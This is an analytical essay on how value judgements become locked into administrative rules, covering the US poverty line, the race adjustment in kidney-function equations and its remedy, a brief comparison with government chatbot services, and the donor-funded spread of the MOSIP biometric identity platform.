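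Orshansky started with food because it was the only major expense with an accepted minimum standard. She used the Department of Agriculture's cheapest food plan, the "economy" plan, which the department meant for "temporary or emergency use when funds are low". In 1963 it cost a family of four about $1,043 a year, or 71 cents per person per day. A 1955 survey had found that families of three or more spent about a third of their after-tax income on food, so she multiplied the plan's cost by three and got $3,128.

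The one-third figure is an average across families of all incomes, not poor families alone. Orshansky imagined a middle-income family cutting all its spending in proportion until its food budget matched the economy plan. She assumed that the family's remaining spending on rent, clothes and everything else would then also be just enough.

She could have defended other numbers. She also calculated a line from the slightly more generous "low-cost" food plan, and a different government survey would have given a multiplier of just over four. (She preferred the 1955 survey, which asked about food item by item and usually picked up more spending.) For a family of four in 1963, the combinations come out as follows:

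| Food plan | Multiplied by 3 | Multiplied by 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Economy | $3,128 | About $4,170 |
| Low-cost | $4,005 | About $5,340 |

The top figure is some 70% higher than the one that became official.

The government has never repeated the multiplication. HHS's *Frequently Asked Questions Related to the Poverty Guidelines and Poverty*, from the Department of Health and Human Services, explains that the line has since risen only with consumer prices. For two adults and two children, the 2024 line was $31,812, as KELO, a local news outlet, reported. The price index went from 313.689 in 2024 to 321.943 in 2025, according to HHS's *2026 Poverty Guidelines Computations*. The update is then:

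$31,812 × 321.943 ÷ 313.689 = $32,649

The Census Bureau uses poverty thresholds to count the poor. The Department of Health and Human Services simplifies these into the poverty guidelines, which programmes use to decide who qualifies. The 2026 guideline for a family of four is $33,000 everywhere except Alaska and Hawaii.

### The judgements in the number

Orshansky published both of her lines, and the Office of Economic Opportunity (OEO), which ran the War on Poverty, chose the lower one in May 1965. *The Development of the Orshansky Poverty Thresholds*, Fisher's longer history, quotes an internal memo that gives the reason. According to the memo, the higher line "cannot be characterized as excessive", but the first task was to reach "the hard-core poor". That was a reasonable priority for a new agency. But the lower line set a low standard of need, since a family that spent only what the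 economy plan cost had about one chance in ten of eating a good diet.

Because the line follows prices, it buys roughly what it bought in 1963, while most Americans have become much richer. The line for a family of four was about half the median family income then and is less than a third now. A fixed line is right if poverty means going without basic goods, and a falling poverty rate is then real progress. But if poverty means being unable to live in a way that other people would find acceptable, the line has been getting worse at measuring it for sixty years. Orshansky's colleague Ida Merriam took the second view, writing in 1967 that a line adjusted only for prices should not be acceptable in twenty years, or perhaps even in five.

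The official measure counts cash income before tax and leaves out food aid, housing subsidies and tax credits. A bigger tax credit for poor families therefore does not lower the official poverty rate, even if it lifts their incomes well above the poverty line. The measure used pre-tax income because the only good national survey recorded income that way. Orshansky knew that this did not match her after-tax thresholds, but the mismatch hardly mattered at the time because poor families paid little income tax. It matters now because Congress delivers so much of its help through the tax system.

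The thresholds are also the same in Manhattan as in rural Mississippi, although rents are not.

The poverty line is lower for older people who live alone, though nobody seems to have decided that it should be. In 2022 it was $15,225 for someone under 65 and $14,036 for someone older, according to the Congressional Research Service's *An Introduction to Poverty Measurement* (2024). Fisher explains that food plans for older people cost less, and multiplying food costs to set the line carried that difference into the whole budget. Orshansky never claimed that older people need less for rent or heating. The guidelines ignore age, so no one loses a benefit because of this, but poverty among older people looks rarer than it would with a single line.

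### From working definition to law

SSA staff began to worry about the frozen standard within months of OEO's decision. In April 1968 they proposed recalculating the line with a newer version of the economy food plan, which cost 8% more, and technical staff from the other agencies agreed. Updating both the food plan and the multiplier would have raised the line by 25% to 30%, but the group thought changing the multiplier needed more study.

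The agreement collapsed in June, when it became clear that the 8% rise would add about 2.8 million people to the 1967 poverty count. OEO and the Council of Economic Advisers withdrew their support for the increase, which their representatives had accepted. OEO was already using the line to run several of its programmes, and a higher one would have disrupted their budgets and rules. In July the Bureau of the Budget, the White House office that oversaw federal statistics, ordered that the line stay unchanged. An SSA paper the following February predicted that "this kind of difficulty will be faced by any Administration" that runs programmes on such an index.

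A committee then spent several months reviewing the line and made two changes. It tied the line to consumer prices in general instead of food prices, and it narrowed the gap between the lines for farm families and other families. The first change raised the 1967 line for a family of four by about 2%, a quarter of the increase SSA had wanted. On 29 August 1969 the Bureau of the Budget made the revised line the official measure for federal statistics. Orshansky told a newspaper that the decision "tends to freeze the poverty line".

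By then Congress and the agencies were adding rules that depended on the poverty line. A 1972 law required the guidelines to be updated yearly, and a 1974 law began to distribute school funding by the number of children below the line. The Office of Management and Budget cautioned in *Statistical Policy Directive 14* (1978) that the thresholds "were not developed for administrative use in any specific program". Congress then wrote them into the *Omnibus Budget Reconciliation Act of 1981*, which defines the poverty line for community grants as the official line, adjusted for consumer prices.

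HHS's current list of major federal uses of the poverty guidelines has 34 entries. Three are immigration or tax forms, and the rest are programmes, including SNAP, parts of Medicaid, Head Start, school meals and legal aid. An HHS page last reviewed in 2019 has 41 entries, including tax credits for health insurance and student loan repayment plans, which the current list omits. HHS doesn't present either list as complete. Some states, courts, utilities and drug companies also use the guidelines.

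The Congressional Research Service points out that no statute sets the official measure itself. The White House budget office could therefore revise the formula without asking Congress, but the revision would carry over to the guidelines and change who qualifies for dozens of programmes. It would also affect spending, which the officials responsible for the statistics do not control.

### A second measure beside the first

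In 1995 a National Academy of Sciences panel recommended instead basing the thresholds on what families spend on food, clothing, shelter and utilities, adjusting them for local costs, and subtracting work and medical expenses from income. Government researchers continued to work on the idea, and the Census Bureau first published the Supplemental Poverty Measure (SPM) in 2011.

The SPM starts with the median amount families spend on those basics, plus telephone and internet. It uses 83% of that amount as a modest budget, then adds a fifth to that budget for everything else. Since 0.83 × 1.2 is 0.996, the basic threshold is almost exactly what a typical family spends on the essentials, and it rises when typical families spend more. For two adults and two children in 2025, the Bureau of Labor Statistics puts it at $41,701 for renters and $34,326 for owners without a mortgage. The SPM also counts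 tax credits and food aid as income. The 83% is as much a judgement as Orshansky's choice of food plan, but it is newer, and the Census Bureau is allowed to revise it.

The latest rates come from the Congressional Research Service's *Poverty in the United States in 2025* (2026):

| Share in poverty, 2025 | Official measure | SPM |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 10.2% | 13.1% |
| Under 18 | 13.4% | 13.4% |
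| 18 to 64 | 9.2% | 12.3% |
| 65 and over | 9.8% | 15.4% |

The gap between the two measures is largest among older people, who pay the most out of pocket for medical care. Over the year, the official rate fell from 10.7% to its lowest level since the series began in 1959, while the SPM rate did not measurably change. Much of that difference may depend on whether the definition of need rises with living standards. The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities' *Official Poverty Measure and Anchored Supplemental Poverty Measure Show Poverty Rate Declined* reports that poverty also fell under a version of the SPM whose thresholds rise only with prices.

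The Supplemental Poverty Measure (SPM) gives readers of poverty statistics a corrected figure, but it has not helped families whose income is just above the cut-off for a benefit. The government did not design the SPM for deciding eligibility and has not used it to replace the old poverty line.

### Stuck, or still useful?

There is a good case that the old line survives because it works well. It allows comparisons back to 1959, before many of today's anti-poverty programmes existed. It is also very easy to maintain. In April 2025 HHS dismissed the team that set the guidelines, and Fortune (2025) reported fears that an error could shut millions of people out of programmes they were entitled to. A government shutdown then left the price index without a figure for October. HHS averaged the other 11 months and published the new guidelines in the Federal Register (2026) on 15 January, as usual.

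The SPM would be much harder to run as an eligibility test. It relies on estimates of taxes, medical costs and the value of benefits, and some of the data behind them are poor. The survey it uses recorded $42.1 billion of SNAP benefits in 2025, but the programme paid out $95.8 billion. Caseworkers would need far more paperwork to work all of this out for every applicant, and applicants would make more mistakes.

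But simplicity does not explain why the line still rests on a spending survey from 1955. In 1973 a federal subcommittee recommended recalculating the food budget and the multiplier every ten years, and revising the previous decade's figures each time to keep the years comparable. The government made no change, although the updated line would have been just as easy for a caseworker to use and would have kept most of the continuity.

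Money is a bigger reason the line has not changed. A higher line would let more people into programmes such as SNAP, which pay everyone who qualifies, so those programmes would cost more. Most of the programmes on HHS's list have fixed budgets, so they would have to spread the same money across more people or leave more people without help. Local adjustments would also leave some people worse off. The SPM poverty rate is 4.8 percentage points above the official rate in the West but about the same as the official rate in the Midwest, so a line that followed housing costs could move money from the Midwest to the West. Economists who require proof of an avoidable loss before calling something a failure would not find it here, because one group's gains would come largely at another's expense.

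The changes the government did make fit this explanation. In 1981 it abolished separate thresholds for farm families and for families headed by women, after a Justice Department task force had found that the latter discriminated against women. The committee behind the reform was looking for changes that nobody would expect to affect the number of poor people much.

Rules that depend on the poverty line have also protected people on low incomes. In 2019 the budget office asked for comments on different price indexes. The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities (2019) objected that the office was considering smaller annual increases in the line, and the Coalition on Human Needs (2019) warned that the guidelines would gradually shrink and people would lose benefits. The government still uses the old index. Campaigners for the poor were thus defending the update rule for a line that many experts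 consider out of date. CEPR, a Washington think tank, has suggested that the government stop using the line for statistics but leave the programmes unchanged.

The eligibility rules that depended on the poverty line only partly explain why it stayed in place. OEO's programmes were only three years old in 1968, and the Council of Economic Advisers objected separately that no government could raise the line in a year of good employment. Political objections like this can keep a choice in place even when no eligibility rules depend on it.

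Congress can also work around the formula without changing it. Many programmes set their limit at a multiple of the guidelines, such as 185%, which is now $61,050 for a family of four. Federal housing programmes mostly use local median incomes instead, which reflect both living standards and geography. The frozen line therefore does less harm than its age suggests, which also reduces the pressure on Congress to fix it. A multiple can make a programme more generous, but it doesn't adjust for local living costs, and it keeps pace with living standards only if Congress keeps raising it.

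On the whole, the evidence supports a limited form of lock-in. The formula is easy to rewrite and the government has a better statistical measure, but replacing the line in the eligibility rules would require more money and cause more political trouble than any administration so far has been willing to accept. Replacement is also harder because the 1969 settlement gave no agency the main responsibility for maintaining the definition. When American doctors came to doubt the race adjustment in kidney tests, professional bodies took responsibility for replacing it, but nobody in Washington has had the equivalent responsibility for the poverty line.

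## The race adjustment in kidney tests

For about two decades, American laboratories multiplied estimates of Black patients' kidney function by a fixed factor. This made their kidneys look healthier than those of other patients with the same blood test result, and it delayed some Black patients from qualifying for a transplant. Doctors agreed on a replacement formula in 2021. In 2023 the national transplant network began to restore the waiting time that patients had lost, a type of remedy that was never offered in the history of the poverty line.

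### An estimate of 18

The glomerular filtration rate (GFR) is the speed at which the kidneys filter blood. Measuring it directly requires injecting a substance and tracking how fast the body clears it, so doctors usually estimate it from creatinine, a waste product that builds up in the blood as the kidneys fail. The estimate, or eGFR, is given in millilitres per minute, scaled to a standard body size. Healthy young adults usually have an eGFR above 90, and one that stays below 60 counts as chronic kidney disease.

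The first widely used equation came out of a 1999 study called Modification of Diet in Renal Disease (MDRD). A research group, the Chronic Kidney Disease Epidemiology Collaboration (CKD-EPI), published a more accurate one in 2009. Both equations multiplied the result for Black patients by a number greater than one. *The Implication of Dropping Race from the MDRD Equation to Estimate GFR* (Yap, Prysyazhnyuk and colleagues, 2021) gives the multiplier as 1.212 in the widely used form of the older equation. *Use of Race in Kidney Function Estimation* gives it as 1.159 in the newer one.

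Take two patients of the same age and sex with the same creatinine, whose eGFR is 18 before any adjustment for race. If one of them is Black, the 2009 equation gives that patient:

18 × 1.159 = 20.9

The difference affects when patients start to gain priority for a transplant. Under the rule reproduced in *6 Month Waiting Time Modification/ 1 Year Race-Neutral eGFR Calculations Monitoring Report* (Howell, 2023), adults on the waiting list start to gain waiting time, and with it priority, once they have an eGFR of 20 or less or begin regular dialysis. Only the patient with an eGFR of 18 qualifies, not the one with 20.9. To qualify by eGFR, a Black patient's unadjusted estimate had to fall to 17.3 (20 divided by 1.159). For someone whose kidney function declines by two points a year, the fall from 20 to 17.3 takes about 16 months.

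### Why race stayed in

The researchers had a statistical reason for the multiplier. Creatinine comes from muscle, so its level in the blood depends on more than the kidneys. In their data, Black participants had higher creatinine on average than other participants with the same measured GFR. Ignoring this difference would have underestimated Black patients' kidney function, so the researchers included race in the regression, which produced the multiplier.

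The 1999 study also included an explanation for the difference, that "on average, black persons have greater muscle mass than white persons". *A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation* quotes this statement and calls it a misconception without evidence. According to an Associated Press report in Newsday, the early studies also included few Black patients. The 2009 equation was based on stronger data, with 2,601 Black participants out of 8,254, and the average difference remained. The muscle theory can be wrong even if the difference in the data is real.

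But a real average difference does not settle whether the equation should use it. The multiplier gave every Black patient the same correction, whatever their build or ancestry. An estimate that is too high can delay a specialist visit or a transplant, while one that is too low can lead to a needless diagnosis or keep a patient off a useful drug, so deciding which error to risk is a value judgment. The researchers aimed for the smallest average error within each group, and by that standard race belonged in the equation. They kept race when they simplified the equation in 2000, adjusted its weights in 2006, replaced it with a new one in 2009 and added a second blood marker in 2012.

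The 2012 work included an equation that used only the second marker, cystatin C, left out race and was about as accurate as the creatinine equation, according to *New Creatinine- and Cystatin C–Based Equations to Estimate GFR without Race* (Inker, Eneanya and colleagues, 2021). Few laboratories used it, since they were set up to measure creatinine and cystatin C was harder to get quickly and cheaply. The multiplier therefore lasted partly because of some lock-in to a technology, but mostly because the people in charge of the equation thought it was correct.

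### A rule that never mentioned race

Laboratories programmed the equation into their systems and began to report an eGFR automatically alongside creatinine. Clinical guidelines recommended eGFR as the initial test of kidney function. *Kidney function estimation equations* describes how the 2009 version of the equation spread worldwide, with a recommendation from the international guideline body KDIGO. Family doctors could use the equation's results every day without having heard of the regression behind it.

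The transplant rule used the same number, with a cut-off of 20, but left the calculation to hospitals. The United Network for Organ Sharing (UNOS), the non-profit that has long run the transplant network, has asked a judge to dismiss a proposed class action, arguing that its policy was "silent" on how hospitals calculated the scores, according to Law360's *Organ Network Says Kidney Race Bias Claims Can't Proceed*. Whatever the court decides, this fairly describes how a rule that depends on another calculation can import a value choice its writers never wrote down.

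One warning sign was that national statistics showed less recorded chronic kidney disease among Black Americans than among white Americans, but more kidney failure. Yap and colleagues suggest that inflated estimates of kidney function could partly explain this. They recalculated the results of 327 Black outpatients at one New York centre, using the older equation without its multiplier. Of the patients in stage 4, the last stage before kidney failure, 36% moved into stage 5. But researchers had many other explanations for the national pattern, so it put little pressure on anyone to examine the formula.

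### The reversal

Hospital systems could remove the race adjustment without anyone's permission, and medical students supplied much of the pressure to do so. The medical journal AJMC reported that a campaign led by students, especially Black students, persuaded the University of Washington's hospitals to drop race from the calculation. Popular Science describes petitions at other leading medical schools, many of which set up task forces and then removed the multiplier.

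Some kidney specialists objected to the method more than the aim. Chi-yuan Hsu, head of nephrology at the University of California, San Francisco, wanted race out of the equation but expected its removal to do harm as well as good. In 2020 Andrew Levey, who had led the work on the 2009 equation, and several co-authors called for "a more cautious approach" that would keep the estimates accurate, according to the medical news site MDedge. They suggested telling patients that the equation uses race, letting them decline to identify themselves by race, and measuring cystatin C more often.

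In July 2020 the National Kidney Foundation and the American Society of Nephrology set up a joint task force, which included two African American patients. The foundation's *Removing Race from Diagnosing Kidney Disease and Addressing Health Inequities* recounts that, after ten months of work and public comment, the task force unanimously recommended a new equation without race. Levey's research group had built it when Inker and colleagues, with Levey as last author, reran the regression behind the 2009 equation without race. They had kept the records of all 8,254 participants, so they did not need to recruit anyone new to develop the equation. They then tested it on 4,050 other people.

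The task force could only recommend the change. The Department of Veterans Affairs gave its laboratories until 1 April 2022 to switch, and most reported doing so, according to the AMA's *Replacing the faulty formula that led to inequity in kidney care*. Adoption has been slower elsewhere, and McGovern (2026), in *From Equation to Equity*, still describes it as uneven across health systems.

The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN) sets binding national rules for sharing donated organs. Its board voted on 27 June 2022 to ban race-based calculations for transplant purposes, and the ban took effect a month later at every kidney transplant programme in the country.

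### Giving back the time

The ban helped new patients but left people already on the list with the late start dates the old formula had given them. "You can't just leave them behind," says Martha Pavlakis, a former chair of the network's kidney committee, in WHYY's *A biased test kept thousands of Black people from getting a kidney*. The board unanimously approved a remedy on 5 December 2022 (OPTN, *Modify Waiting Time for Candidates Affected by Race-Inclusive Estimated Glomerular Filtration Rate*). From 5 January 2023, hospitals had a year to tell all their kidney candidates about the remedy, search for those who qualified and apply for their missing waiting time.

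For each candidate, the hospital had to find an old result that was above 20 with the race adjustment and would have been 20 or less without it. A guide from the Organ Donation Alliance (2023) lists the acceptable evidence. If a laboratory report had printed two values, one for Black patients and one for everyone else, the hospital could send in the report. Otherwise it could recalculate the result by applying a later formula to the old creatinine reading and the patient's age and sex, because the reading itself does not depend on the equation.

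Progress was slow at first. By July 2023 the network had completed 6,103 corrections, but only 12 of 232 active kidney programmes had certified that they were finished. Half of the corrections credited patients with 1.7 years or more of waiting time, and the largest credited 16.4 years.

By June 2025 hospitals had obtained waiting-time credit for 21,119 candidates, according to a study by Rohan Khazanchi and colleagues that HealthDay (2026) summarises. The median credit was still 1.7 years, on a list where the wait averages three to five years. The credits totalled 51,061 years, and the mean of about 2.4 years per person was higher than the median because a minority gained much more. Of the credited candidates, 7,484 received a kidney during the study period.

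The study also estimated the remedy's effect on transplant rates. Among Black candidates, the rate rose by 5.3 transplants per 1,000 listings when the policy began, then declined in parallel with the rate for everyone else. Other candidates saw no significant change, but they may still have received fewer transplants than they would have without the remedy, since each kidney can go to only one person. If all the extra transplants had used kidneys that would otherwise have gone to them, their rate would have fallen by only about 2.4 per 1,000, because they outnumber Black candidates by more than two to one. A loss that small is hard to detect while the total number of transplants is growing.

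The network's own monitoring is less conclusive. Li (2024), in *2 Year Race-Neutral eGFR Calculations Monitoring Report*, found that a Black candidate's chance of receiving a deceased donor's kidney within a year of listing rose from 23.7% to 26.9% after the ban. For Asian candidates, who had never had a race adjustment, it rose from 18.0% to 21.3%, so something else was clearly helping people get transplants in those years. The share of Black candidates who had to rely on dialysis to start their waiting time fell from 63% to 52%. This is better evidence of the policy's effect, though the ban and the remedy overlapped and Li could not separate them.

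Fewer than a third of Black candidates received any credit. Some had no early test to correct, because doctors discovered their disease only when their kidneys failed. Others may have had test results that nobody found, since these could be years old and held by a different health system in another state. Khazanchi suspects that some transplant centres had more staff to look for them than others. Patients whose old laboratory reports are missing get no credit, even if the formula put them at a serious disadvantage.

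Hospitals must still check each new candidate. Poff (2025), in *Monitor Ongoing eGFR Modification Policy Requirements*, sets out a proposal to require them to record which sources they search and tell every candidate the result, including people who had joined the list since January 2024. Many commenters supported the plan, but transplant hospitals and several of the network's committees complained about the work of reviewing old cases. Undoing the use of race also depends on recording it accurately, because a Black candidate whom a hospital has registered as white will not be considered for the remedy.

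Extra waiting time does not help patients who died before 2023 or those whose doctors never referred them for a transplant.

### What the new equation costs

Inker and colleagues compared three equations with measured GFR in their test group. The median errors, in millilitres per minute, were:

| Equation | Black participants | Other participants |
|---|---|---|
| 2009, with the multiplier | 3.7 too high | 0.5 too high |
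| 2009, multiplier dropped | 7.1 too low | 0.5 too high |
| 2021, recalculated without race | 3.6 too low | 3.9 too high |

For Black participants, the new equation is about as far off as the old one, but in the opposite direction. For everyone else it is less accurate. The gap between the groups' errors grew from 3.2 to 7.6. By the standard used to justify keeping race in the equation for twenty years, the new equation is slightly worse. It is an improvement for those who think that an overestimate harms Black patients more than an underestimate, or that a medical test should not sort people by race. The task force had to make that judgement, and better data would not have settled it. All three equations put at least 85% of people within 30% of their measured GFR, which is accurate enough for many clinical decisions.

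The table is weak evidence about transplants, however, because only 14 of the 579 Black participants in the test group had a measured GFR below 30. *Association of the Estimated Glomerular Filtration Rate With vs Without a Coefficient* looked at sicker patients. Among Black participants with a measured GFR between 15 and 45, the measured average was 31.8. The 2009 equation gave an average of 34.9 with the multiplier and 30.1 without it. Removing the multiplier therefore made the estimate more accurate for people approaching the transplant cut-off, so the case for the network's ban is stronger than the case for changing every laboratory report.

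The benefits and harms of removing the race adjustment are more evenly balanced for diagnosis. Simply dropping the multiplier would have raised the share of Black adults counted as having chronic kidney disease from 5.8% to 10.4%, or about 981,000 more people, according to *Prevalence of Chronic Kidney Disease Among Black Individuals in the US*. The 2021 equation adds fewer diagnoses among Black patients but reduces the number among everyone else. Some Black patients will get treatment earlier and others will get a diagnosis they do not need, while some white and Asian patients will be diagnosed later.

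Drug doses raise the same problem. The kidneys clear many medicines from the body, so doctors lower the dose or avoid the drug when the eGFR is low. An estimate that is too low can lead doctors to withhold a safe treatment from a Black patient, and one that is too high can lead them to give another patient a harmful dose. Healio's *National Kidney Foundation consensus* (2025) reports that a consensus document from the foundation nevertheless recommends using the new equations for decisions about medication and adjusting the result for the patient's actual body size.

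Measuring cystatin C together with creatinine would avoid much of this. The combined equation without race estimates GFR to within 30% of the measured value for more than 90% of people in both groups, and the gap between the groups is smaller. The task force recommended using it more widely, but it requires a second test. No equation can do much for patients who never see a kidney specialist. A study described in Stanford Health Policy's *Removing Race Adjustment in Chronic Kidney Disease Care* concludes that changing the formula is probably not enough to make kidney care fair.

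### What a language model service would lack

The kidney formula was easy to replace because it is a few lines of arithmetic, separate from the blood test, and the transplant rule could keep its cut-off of 20. Most of the expense came from finding old records. A language model has no race coefficient for an engineer to delete. Rewriting the system prompt or switching models to fix one kind of answer may change answers on other subjects, and the agency has to test to find out which.

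The remedy was possible because hospitals had stored the raw inputs. For a language model, the equivalent would be the user's question and any documents, along with the prompt and model version that produced the answer. An agency may have deleted these records to protect privacy, unless a law obliges it to keep them. If it still has them, and the model sorted claims into "simple" and "complex", the agency can do much as the hospitals did and run the old claims through the corrected system to see which labels change.

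A chatbot's advice is harder to rerun than a kidney test calculation. A patient's creatinine was the same whichever equation the laboratory used, but a user's second question to a chatbot depends on the answer to the first. A rerun can show that a claimant would have received more encouraging advice, but no stored record can show whether they would then have appealed.

The lack of a single authority is less of a problem, at least within one service, because a government department can change its own chatbot everywhere at once. The kidney task force could not do that with laboratories. When many agencies use the same model, power is divided between them and the developer. The developer can withdraw a faulty version from all of them but cannot reopen claims, and each agency can reopen only its own.

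The transplant network could also compensate patients with waiting time, which it controlled and could grant without asking a legislature. A benefits agency can similarly accept a late appeal or backdate a payment, though the money has to come from a budget. Its bigger difficulty would be knowing whom to compensate if people had used its chatbot anonymously, because it would have no list of those the chatbot discouraged. The transplant network had a waiting list with a name and recorded race for nearly every candidate.

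## Biometric identity systems spread by donors

American officials and doctors created the poverty line and the kidney formula, and their successors had the authority to revise them. A government that adopts a system from abroad starts with value choices that other people made for another country. Such systems often arrive through technical assistance, which is advice, software, training or staff that a donor, company or foreign state supplies to a government. Some donors now offer AI this way. One Indian design for identifying people by their fingerprints, irises and faces has spread especially widely through such assistance.

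### From Aadhaar to MOSIP

India launched Aadhaar in 2009. It ties a 12-digit number to a person's fingerprints, iris scans and photograph. More than a billion people have an Aadhaar number. According to the Indian government's Press Information Bureau, shops, banks and offices ran over 27 billion Aadhaar checks in 2024–25, or about 19 for every person in the country.

Other governments asked for a system like Aadhaar, but India's government owned the code and kept it closed. According to Hariharan's *Lessons Learned* (2024), donors responded by paying for an open system that "mimicked key design features of Aadhaar". The International Institute of Information Technology in Bangalore began the Modular Open Source Identity Platform (MOSIP) in 2018, and any government may download, run and alter it for free. *MOSIP解説書* (2021), a guide for Japanese technology companies by Japan's economy ministry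 (METI), describes MOSIP as India's identity programme packaged for use in other countries.

Five donors funded MOSIP: the Gates Foundation, Omidyar Network, Tata Trusts, the Norwegian aid agency Norad, and Pratiksha Trust, a charity run by a co-founder of the Indian software company Infosys. By 2022 Omidyar had given $4 million and Pratiksha $1 million, according to Biometric Update's *MOSIP’s growth examined as Asian digital identity schemes expand in reach, applications*. The Gates Foundation gave the most. Its *International Institute of Information Technology Bangalore (IIITB)* (2018) records a first grant of $7.27 million, and its 2021 and 2025 records list another $16 million and $24 million, the last to run until 2029. Hariharan reports that the first phase cost about $8 million, ten times the original estimate, and that the donors kept paying because the software looked likely to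 reach hundreds of millions of people.

At the end of 2025, MOSIP (2025) counted 29 partner countries and more than 161 million registered people. It listed 14 national rollouts:

- in Africa, Burkina Faso, Ethiopia, Morocco, Niger, Nigeria, São Tomé and Príncipe, Togo, Uganda and Zambia
- in Asia and the Pacific, Cambodia, the Philippines, Sri Lanka and Tonga
- in the Caribbean, Saint Vincent and the Grenadines.

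Seven more countries had finished pilots and eight were running them. MOSIP's website also lists 33 "country engagements", a looser category. The Philippines has registered over 90% of its residents, while Sri Lanka has barely begun its rollout. Nigeria is moving the records of 124 million people onto the platform, which would raise the platform's total by about three quarters.

### What the design decides

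Aadhaar and MOSIP both aim to give each person one number for life. This lets an agency detect when someone claims a benefit twice, but it also lets anyone who obtains two agencies' databases link the records. An error in one person's record can also cause them problems at both the clinic and the bank. A country that uses a separate number for each kind of service catches less fraud but exposes people less to these risks.

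To stop people from enrolling twice, a biometric identity system must compare each new person's biometrics with everyone else's, which requires a central database. A smart card that stores its owner's fingerprint on the chip can confirm that the right person is holding it without such a database, but it cannot be used to detect a second card held by the same person under another name. Thieves and police forces both seek access to central databases, and people cannot replace a fingerprint once it is stolen.

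MOSIP's designers tried to limit the second danger. After enrolment, the software compares a fingerprint only with one named person's record, so the police cannot use it to find the owner of a print from a crime scene. This is also a value choice, which many people would welcome. But Hariharan points out that a government can modify the code as it wishes, so it can remove the restriction.

The most consequential choice is how closely a person's fingerprint must match the stored one when they collect a benefit. Software scores the match, and somebody decides the minimum score. Manual work and age wear fingerprints down, so a high minimum wrongly turns away more labourers and old people.

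Suppose 1,000 entitled people and 20 impostors try to collect food. A strict matching threshold turns away 30 of the entitled people and 19 of the impostors, while a looser one turns away five entitled people and 15 impostors. The strict threshold therefore prevents four more thefts but sends 25 more entitled people home without food. As with the kidney formula, the error rates alone do not determine whether wrongly refusing food is worse than wrongly handing it out. Letting shopkeepers accept another document would help those 25 people, but it would also make cheating easier for dishonest shopkeepers. If even one Aadhaar check in a thousand wrongly failed, India would have about 27 million such failures a year.

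### The ration shops of Jharkhand

India's largest social protection programme sells low-income households five kilos of subsidised grain per person per month through local shops. In 2016, the state of Jharkhand began requiring a fingerprint check at these shops. Scroll.in reported an early calculation by the economist Jean Drèze, based on government data, that ration-card holders in Ranchi, the district around the state capital, received only 49% of their entitlement once the check was compulsory. That figure has no comparison group. Dealers in Jharkhand had stolen grain for years, so households would have received less than their full entitlement even without the check.

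An experiment in ten other districts of the state provided the comparison. The state government let three economists randomise which of 132 sub-districts introduced the check first, so 87 started early and 45 carried on as before. About 15 million people in the area were entitled to rations. The researchers measured leakage, most of which is theft, by comparing what households in both groups said they had received with what the government had sent to the shops.

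*Identity Verification Standards in Welfare Programs* (Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar, 2025) concludes that corruption fell during the reforms but that 1.5 to 2 million legitimate beneficiaries lost access to benefits at some point. The 2020 working paper of the same title reports very different results for two stages of the reforms.

The fingerprint check alone did not measurably reduce leakage. It can stop a dealer from inventing customers, but not from scanning a real customer's finger and handing over too little grain. The average household received about as much food as before, but its costs of collecting the food, mainly time and wasted trips, rose by about 17%. Households that had not linked anyone's Aadhaar number to their ration card, nearly a quarter of the total, lost about 10% of their benefits.

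Leakage fell only in the second stage, from July 2017, when the state began using the devices' records to decide how much grain to send. Until then it had sent every shop a full month's supply. A shop that was due 1,000 kilos and recorded sales of 900 should have had 100 kilos left, so the state would now send only 900. If the dealer had sold those 100 kilos privately, the next month's customers had to share what arrived. The state also counted grain that should have been left over from earlier months, back to when the devices were installed. After ten such months, this dealer would seem to have a full month's supply in stock and would receive nothing.

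Households bore roughly a fifth to a third of the resulting cut in grain, and the rest came from reduced leakage. The state therefore prevented two to four rupees of theft for every rupee's worth of food that households lost. This estimate is less secure than the randomised result because the state made the change everywhere at once, which allowed only a before-and-after comparison. Someone whose priority is stopping corruption may accept this trade-off, but someone who values a rupee to a hungry family five times as much as a rupee to the treasury will reject it.

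Jharkhand could have avoided much of this harm without giving up biometrics. It could have written off the dealers' old shortages before it began to count, or helped households link their numbers before it required the check. A country that adopts a similar design can choose a gentler transition if it knows what happened in Jharkhand and looks for the same problem at home. MOSIP's review of 2025 gives figures for registrations, integrations and training courses, but not for people the systems wrongly refused.

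### How aid carries a design

In *The Iron Cage Revisited* (1983), the sociologists Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell proposed three reasons why organisations in the same field grow alike even when this does not make them work better. Organisations yield to those whose money or approval they need. When they are unsure what to do, they copy others that seem successful, partly because this makes them look legitimate. They also hire professionals with the same training.

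The clearest case of pressure in MOSIP's spread comes from India. It is giving Sri Lanka grants for a MOSIP-based identity system on condition that an Indian firm builds it, according to *Understanding MOSIP* (2026), a report by the trade news site Biometric Update. The condition does not specify how strict a fingerprint check should be, though a firm that has worked on Indian systems may well suggest the settings it knows.

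The influence of development banks is harder to establish. The World Bank is financing Ethiopia's identity programme with $350 million, and it supports Nigeria's together with the European Investment Bank and the French development agency. The Bank's identity specialists can contribute to the planning as well as the budget, which gives them an opportunity to insist on a design, but this does not show that any loan required MOSIP or biometric checks. The order of events in Ethiopia suggests that the Bank did not impose MOSIP there. Ethiopian engineers downloaded the code and were testing it in 2019 and 2020, before they had any agreement with MOSIP and years before the Bank approved its loan.

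Shared training is much better documented. By December 2025 MOSIP had trained more than 2,500 people from 99 countries. A contractor that wants MOSIP's endorsement as a systems integrator (a firm that assembles and installs such systems) must put engineers through MOSIP's academy and complete a test installation. Governments can try a model system at a demonstration centre in Bangalore and pick compatible scanners from an online catalogue. Advisers also carry lessons between countries. Biometric Update's *Madagascar signs with MOSIP for national digital ID pilot, plans 1K enrollments* describes a consultant, Jaume Dubois, who worked on one West African rollout and then published recommendations for other French-speaking countries. Each new adopter adds to the trained engineers and tested equipment available to the next, a source of increasing returns.

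MOSIP also looked for customers. Its president calls the method "organized diffusion" and compares it to the way companies expand distribution. In 2018 the team noticed that a few people in the Philippines had joined an online talk at 3 a.m. local time, and contacted them. The Philippines became one of MOSIP's first adopters and is still its largest.

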